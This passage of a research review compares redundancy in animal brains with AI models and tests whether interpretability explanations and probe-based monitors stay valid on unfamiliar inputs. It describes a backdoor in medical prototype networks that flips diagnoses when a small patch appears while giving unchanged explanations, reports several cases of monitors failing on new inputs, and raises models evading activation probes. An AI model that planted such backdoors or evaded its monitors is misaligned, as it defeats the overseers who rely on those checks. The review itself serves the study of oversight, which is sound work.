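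The results are quite different in another area of the mouse cortex, which is modular but has no spare copies. Each hemisphere there mainly controls eye movements towards the opposite side. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato suppressed this area in one hemisphere, which impaired movements to the opposite side on the first day. After several days of repeated suppression, the impairment was much smaller because the other hemisphere had become less specialized for the side it normally controls. Suppressing the area in both hemispheres removed the recovered movements.

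Mice recovered a duplicated plan within about a second but took days to compensate for the loss of a specialist. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks and brain areas differ, but it fits the idea that a lone specialist has no backup. The slower recovery also shows how plastic brains are. An AI model with fixed weights could not recover the way Sato's mice did.

Duplicate hemispheres don't protect against every failure either, because a system with spare copies of one component can still depend on another. The premotor area exchanges signals with parts of the cerebellum while a mouse plans its lick. In *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning*, briefly disturbing those parts early in the wait erased their information about the coming lick, and it didn't return.

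Redundancy, rather than a lack of specialization, therefore protected the mice. Language models have redundancy too, in their backup attention heads, but they weren't designed with separate compartments to stop damage from spreading.

### A bottleneck between brain and muscles

A brain doesn't always have room for spare copies. In a fruit fly, only about 300 pairs of neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord that controls the body's muscles. In *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior*, Nande, Dubinkina and colleagues (2022) built a simple model of this bottleneck.

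The model's input layer has 100 neurons, one for each behaviour. A hidden layer connects them to 100 motor neurons, and each behaviour requires a specific set of ten motor neurons to be active. In the random version of the task, any ten motor neurons can go together. In the fully modular version, the behaviours form five groups of 20, and each group uses its own 20 motor neurons. The researchers trained the network on each version, then forced each hidden neuron in turn to stay on and counted the behaviours that the network still produced correctly.

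With hidden layers of equal size, networks trained on the modular version were more robust. They also needed far fewer hidden neurons to learn at least 98% of the behaviours. But when the researchers compared each version at its own minimum size, the order was reversed:

| Version | Smallest hidden layer that worked | Behaviours unaffected at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 35 neurons | 80% |
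| Fully modular | 13 neurons | about 40% |

This is partly because one neuron makes up about 3% of a layer of 35 but nearly 8% of a layer of 13. One faulty neuron also changed an average of 60 behaviours, and each group had only 20, so the damage must often have spread beyond one module to several groups.

The modular task is also easier. A random behaviour can use any of about 17 trillion sets of ten motor neurons, so specifying one takes about 44 bits, while a modular behaviour can use only about 185,000 sets within its group, which takes 17.5 bits. A strict test of the brittleness claim would compare a modular and a non-modular network on the same task. Nande and colleagues compared networks trained on different tasks, and the modular networks became modular inside because their task was modular.

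Spare capacity probably explains the reversal. At 35 hidden neurons, the modular version has 22 more than it needs, while the random version has none to spare. A developer who finds that a modular design needs fewer neurons can keep the extra ones for a sturdier network or remove them for a smaller but more fragile one.

Nande and colleagues got similar results when they switched hidden neurons off or forced two on at once. They also report that modularity makes the effect of forcing a neuron on depend more on what the fly was trying to do, as in experiments on real flies. In their model, this adds little to the finding about robustness, because no two commands produced the same behaviour and their measure of this dependence is therefore the share of unaffected behaviours multiplied by a constant.

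### What the comparison with AI can support

Silencing a hemisphere is similar to deleting experts or attention heads from a model. Both test the effects of internal damage. Such damage matters more for animals than for AI models, because neurons die and brains suffer strokes, while a model's weights can be restored from a backup.

Spare copies that protect against damage may help little with an unfamiliar input. Two copies of the same vision module, given the same picture of a road partly hidden by fog, will probably make the same mistake. In Chen and colleagues' mice, the two hemispheres almost always indicated the same choice, so a pole that felt misleading would probably have misled both. Copies that work differently from each other, like those in Allingham and colleagues' ensembles of experts, can help more.

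Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* that the effects of silencing spread beyond the neurons researchers target, because neurons are connected over many distances. An ablation in an artificial network directly changes only the chosen units, though later layers still react to the change.

In the recording studies, no one made the monkeys' neurons more or less mixed to see what would happen, as Leavitt and Morcos did with class selectivity in image classifiers. The monkeys had also practised their tasks for a long time. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions in their generalization test were new to the decoder but not to the monkeys, which had experienced them all repeatedly. They assume that the result would carry over to situations that are new to the monkeys but not too different from familiar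 ones.

A few recordings come closer to testing that assumption. A seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reports that mice exploring a square arena had a code for position in the prefrontal cortex that extended from the parts they had explored to the parts they hadn't. This is encouraging for orderly codes in general, but it doesn't show whether a brain with more specialized neurons would have done better or worse.

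## Whether explanations and monitors still hold when inputs change

In a new setting, a model may keep giving right answers even though the explanation its overseers rely on is no longer true or a monitor they built no longer works. This kind of brittleness is easy to miss because the answers still look fine.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B that seemed to stand for "mentions of living rooms". On English sentences it had an AUC of 0.99, which means that in 99% of random pairs it gave a sentence with the phrase a higher score than a sentence without it. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The feature's label was too broad because it responded to the English phrase but not the French one, and no test on English text could have revealed that.

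### Models built around named concepts

Making a model depend on its explanations can make them more reliable. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on a few concepts that people have named, then calculates its answer from those scores alone. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested whether such a model is harder to attack.

Their model rates the emotions in music. It scores a recording on seven qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then uses weighted sums of those scores to produce eight emotion ratings, such as sadness and tension. They compared it with a network that rates emotions directly, and with one that has the same seven-number bottleneck but wasn't trained to make the numbers match those qualities. They also made adversarially trained versions of both. After training each version ten times, they changed the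 inputs very slightly to make the emotion ratings as wrong as possible.

The attack did much less damage to the concept model than to the two ordinary networks, and about as much as to the adversarially trained ones. On unaltered music, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.67 for the concept model, 0.73 for the direct network and 0.70 for the network with the unlabelled bottleneck. It was 0.67 and 0.66 for the adversarially trained versions, so both methods of gaining robustness lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

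This counts against the brittleness claim, but the named concepts may not be why the concept model was more robust. The ordinary networks learned from only 360 film-music excerpts, while the concept model also learned from 5,000 excerpts that musicians had rated. Extra data alone can make a network more robust. A fairer control would be a network trained on the same 5,000 excerpts to predict seven random mixtures of the musicians' ratings. Its bottleneck would hold the same information, but the numbers in it would not correspond to named concepts.

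Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one task. Their attack was fairly crude, because each step was twice as large as the total change it allowed, so every step pushed each input value to one end of its permitted range. They measured errors in the emotions rather than in the seven concept scores. Since the model calculates eight emotions from only seven concepts, a large error in the concepts would normally affect at least one emotion. The explanations therefore probably held up too, but it would be better to measure errors in the concept scores directly.

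### Birds explained by cars

A prototype network explains its answers by matching parts of a new image to stored parts of training images, such as one bird's wing to another's. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how meaningful these explanations are, using a bird classifier called ProtoViT. They replaced each stored bird part with the part of a car photograph that the network scored as most similar, then adjusted the model to work with the car parts.

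| Image encoder | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

The two larger encoders lost only 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although their explanations had become absurd. One model recognized a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight (similarity score 3.23 out of 4).

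The high accuracy is less surprising because the researchers chose car parts that the network already treated much like the bird parts they replaced. The swap changed the calculation little and mainly changed the pictures attached to it. But this is also worrying. If the model works almost as well with a picture of a headlight, the original picture of an eye didn't show what the model was comparing either, and it looked convincing only because people expect the model to compare eyes with eyes.

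Explanations can also hide an attack. In another experiment, Baniecki and Biecek retrained medical prototype networks to reverse their diagnosis when an image had a small patch in the corner, while giving nearly the same explanation as they would without the patch. A doctor who checked the highlighted regions would therefore have little reason to suspect the patch. On skin lesions, the patch changed the prediction in 82–91% of cases, depending on the encoder, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.1 to 4.8 points.

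Both attacks need access to the model or its training, so they don't measure how often explanations fail by accident. In a test closer to ordinary use, the researchers showed photographs of birds to the medical networks, which were supposed to abstain on images unlike their training data. The networks treated about 65% of the birds as familiar and never abstained.

Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models should resist these attacks better. Training ties each concept to labels that people supplied, so an attacker can't simply swap in another picture, and people can compare a named concept with the image. They base this argument on the models' design and did not test it by attacking one. They also expect versions in which another program generates the concepts to be easier to manipulate.

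### Simplified models that fail in new places

Researchers often simplify a model before they explain it, keeping only the strongest patterns in its activity. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new data.

Researchers trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets and nearly perfect on new ones, but their accuracy fell to about 75% when the nesting was deeper than in training.

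The researchers then simplified the signals that determine which parts of the input an attention head attends to, keeping only the four strongest directions of variation. On familiar arrangements, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, it often failed while the original kept working, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

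Another simplification forced the head to put all its attention on the position it weighted most. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it made the opposite error and did slightly better than the original. This error is more dangerous for an overseer, who could rely on the explanation and trust the original model where it fails.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which may be enough for familiar strings. Harder strings also require finer distinctions, but these account for so little of the variation in the model's activity that the simplification drops them. A simplification that keeps most of the variation can therefore leave out information that matters in a new setting.

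The same thing happened with somewhat larger models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head lowered its agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and it didn't appear for Java code with deeper nesting. The researchers simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit, as Drori did with pronouns, could produce larger errors.

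### Predicting which rule a model will follow

A more ambitious goal is to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs by examining its internals on familiar ones. Gao and colleagues managed this for one bracket-counting circuit. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried it on hundreds of models.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The two rules disagree on a string such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but is not correctly nested.

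All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their accuracy there did not reveal how differently they would behave on strings like this one. Some counted brackets, and some mostly checked the nesting. Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on many familiar strings.

To predict which rule each model would follow on unseen strings, the researchers examined its attention on familiar ones. A string is badly nested if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at any point. In some models, an attention head reliably distinguished the positions where this happened from the rest. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unseen strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head, so its absence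 was much less informative.

The training settings alone often gave better predictions. The table gives the AUC for identifying models that followed the nesting rule.

| Information used | New models with familiar training settings | New models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

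Examining a model's internals was therefore most useful when developers had no experience with similar models. General statistics, such as how concentrated the attention was, worked about as well as the attention head that the researchers could interpret.

These heads did not always help models follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. In models whose heads focused on nesting violations in the new strings, ablation made the models follow the rule less closely, as expected if the heads carry it out. But many models had heads that focused on the positions without violations, and ablation made those models follow the rule more closely. In those models, the heads were a sign that the model had learned the rule, even though they interfered with it.

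This separation between prediction and cause depends on sorting the heads by what they did on the new strings, where a quarter of the relevant heads switched to focusing on violations. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour an overseer would have to go on, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule.

The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average but often had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a component that seems unimportant when ablated on familiar data could still be essential in an unusual case.

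They repeated the study with 79 models that turn statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but it might wrongly move the first auxiliary verb and begin with "Doesn't". Of the models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% mostly chose the right verb in new ones. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models mostly chose the right verb, so checking for such a head predicts success only modestly better than assuming every model will succeed. Ablating the heads had almost no effect.

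Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested tasks such as retrieving facts and following instructions in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that features with a causal role in a model's behaviour predicted its correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did. This need not contradict Li and colleagues' result, because Huang and colleagues predict whether a model's outputs are correct, while Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model has learned. A sign that only correlates with a model's behaviour is useful when there are hundreds of similar models to learn it from. The overseer of a single large model has no such collection, so causal evidence is probably the safer guide.

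### Sparse features and plain probes as monitors

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why their sparse-autoencoder monitors often did worse than ordinary probes on altered inputs. One might expect these monitors to do better in new settings, because each sparse-autoencoder feature is supposed to represent a single concept.

The autoencoder probes might have been relying on irrelevant features that happened to work in training. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a logical-entailment task, far less than the probes had lost on the altered inputs. The main problem was that even relevant features, such as the living-room feature, did not carry over to those inputs.

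This suggests a trade-off between ease of oversight and brittleness, but in the monitor rather than the model. A narrow feature is easy to name but may cover only the form of the concept that people tested. A plain probe can use all of the layer's activity, including signals that are hard to name, and some of those signals may remain useful when the language or style changes.

Other direct comparisons gave mixed results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that autoencoders did worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used both methods to detect whether a question can be answered. Plain probes did better on familiar types of question, but both methods gave very uneven results on other types. By contrast, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production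 with Rakuten* reports that autoencoder probes for personal information carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire has an interest in this result because it sells interpretability tools, but the change from synthetic to real data is realistic, and the advantage may depend on the task.

Plain probes aren't robust in general either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations, both of which are common in real use. *Legible Failures* (2026) had more success with a probe that detects when a model has mixed up details in a text. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, whether the vocabulary changed, the surrounding text changed, or there were more distracting details. With two of these changes at once,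 it still did better on five of the six.

Some of the weakness may be fixable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains probes on how similar a model's activity is to its activity on a set of reference examples. When the data changed from one collection of mathematics problems to another, these probes had an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for standard probes. When the data changed between two collections of harmful text, they did no better than standard probes (0.779 and 0.783).

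### Fitting a feature dictionary to new data

The directions that an autoencoder learns are called its dictionary. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that a dictionary stops fitting because new inputs make the model use different directions. They measure the mismatch as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

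where Π_new keeps only the part of the activity in the directions that the model uses most on the new data, and Π_dict does the same for the dictionary's main directions. The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference, adding them up and taking the square root.

In an example made up for this report, all the activity lies along one direction, and new data rotates that direction by 30°. Δ is then about 0.71, and the dictionary's old direction misses a quarter of the activity's squared magnitude. At 60°, Δ is about 1.22 and the old direction misses three-quarters.

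Their method corrects the mismatch without retraining:

1. Record the model's activity at about 2,000 points in the new data, with no labels, and find the directions it uses most.
2. Rotate the dictionary onto these directions while keeping it as close as possible to the original.
3. Adjust each feature's direction so that the features rebuild the new activity more accurately.

This takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and about three seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with up to four hours for training a new dictionary. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the 32 most important features and measured, on a normalized scale, how far the score of the model's answer fell. A larger fall means the explanation identified features that matter more to the answer.

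| Model and new data | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, prompts that invite false answers | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that invite false answers | 0.789 | 0.794 |

The gains are large for the small models but negligible for Llama, the largest. The geometry explains only part of the problem. On GPT-2, the second step alone reduced Δ to zero but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.74 to 0.44. The third step alone raised the score to 0.85, and the two steps together raised it to 0.96.

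The method also doesn't change the part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active, so it couldn't make the living-room feature respond to French. It can also create a new problem, because the feature keeps its old label while its direction in the model changes. Lim and colleagues note that preserving the features' activity doesn't guarantee that their meanings stay the same. An overseer would need to check the labels again after adapting a dictionary.

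### Checks before relying on an explanation elsewhere

The most direct check is to repeat the original test of the explanation, and any ablations, on data from the new setting. Unlabelled data may be enough to see whether a simplified model still agrees with the full one. Testing a monitor requires some labelled cases, and a few hundred may be too few. A monitor that makes no mistakes on 300 random cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 mistakes in a million conversations.

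Random test cases may also miss the important ones. An overseer can look for inputs on which two plausible explanations lead to different predictions, as Li and colleagues did with brackets, and write down those predictions before running the model. For a prototype or a feature label, the overseer can change the form of the concept while keeping its meaning, for example by translating a phrase. Running a plain probe alongside a sparse feature also helps, because the overseer can look more closely when their results differ.

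None of this covers settings that nobody anticipated, where the overseer needs a warning that an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder directions to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which could help people decide when to stop trusting an explanation. But the medical networks that accepted photographs of birds show that such warnings also need testing on unfamiliar inputs.

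A model that is trying to avoid detection would be even harder to monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists this as an open question, particularly when developers also use a probe's scores to train the model. That training could change the activity the probe measures without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect, so these developers should keep a separate test of the behaviour out of training.
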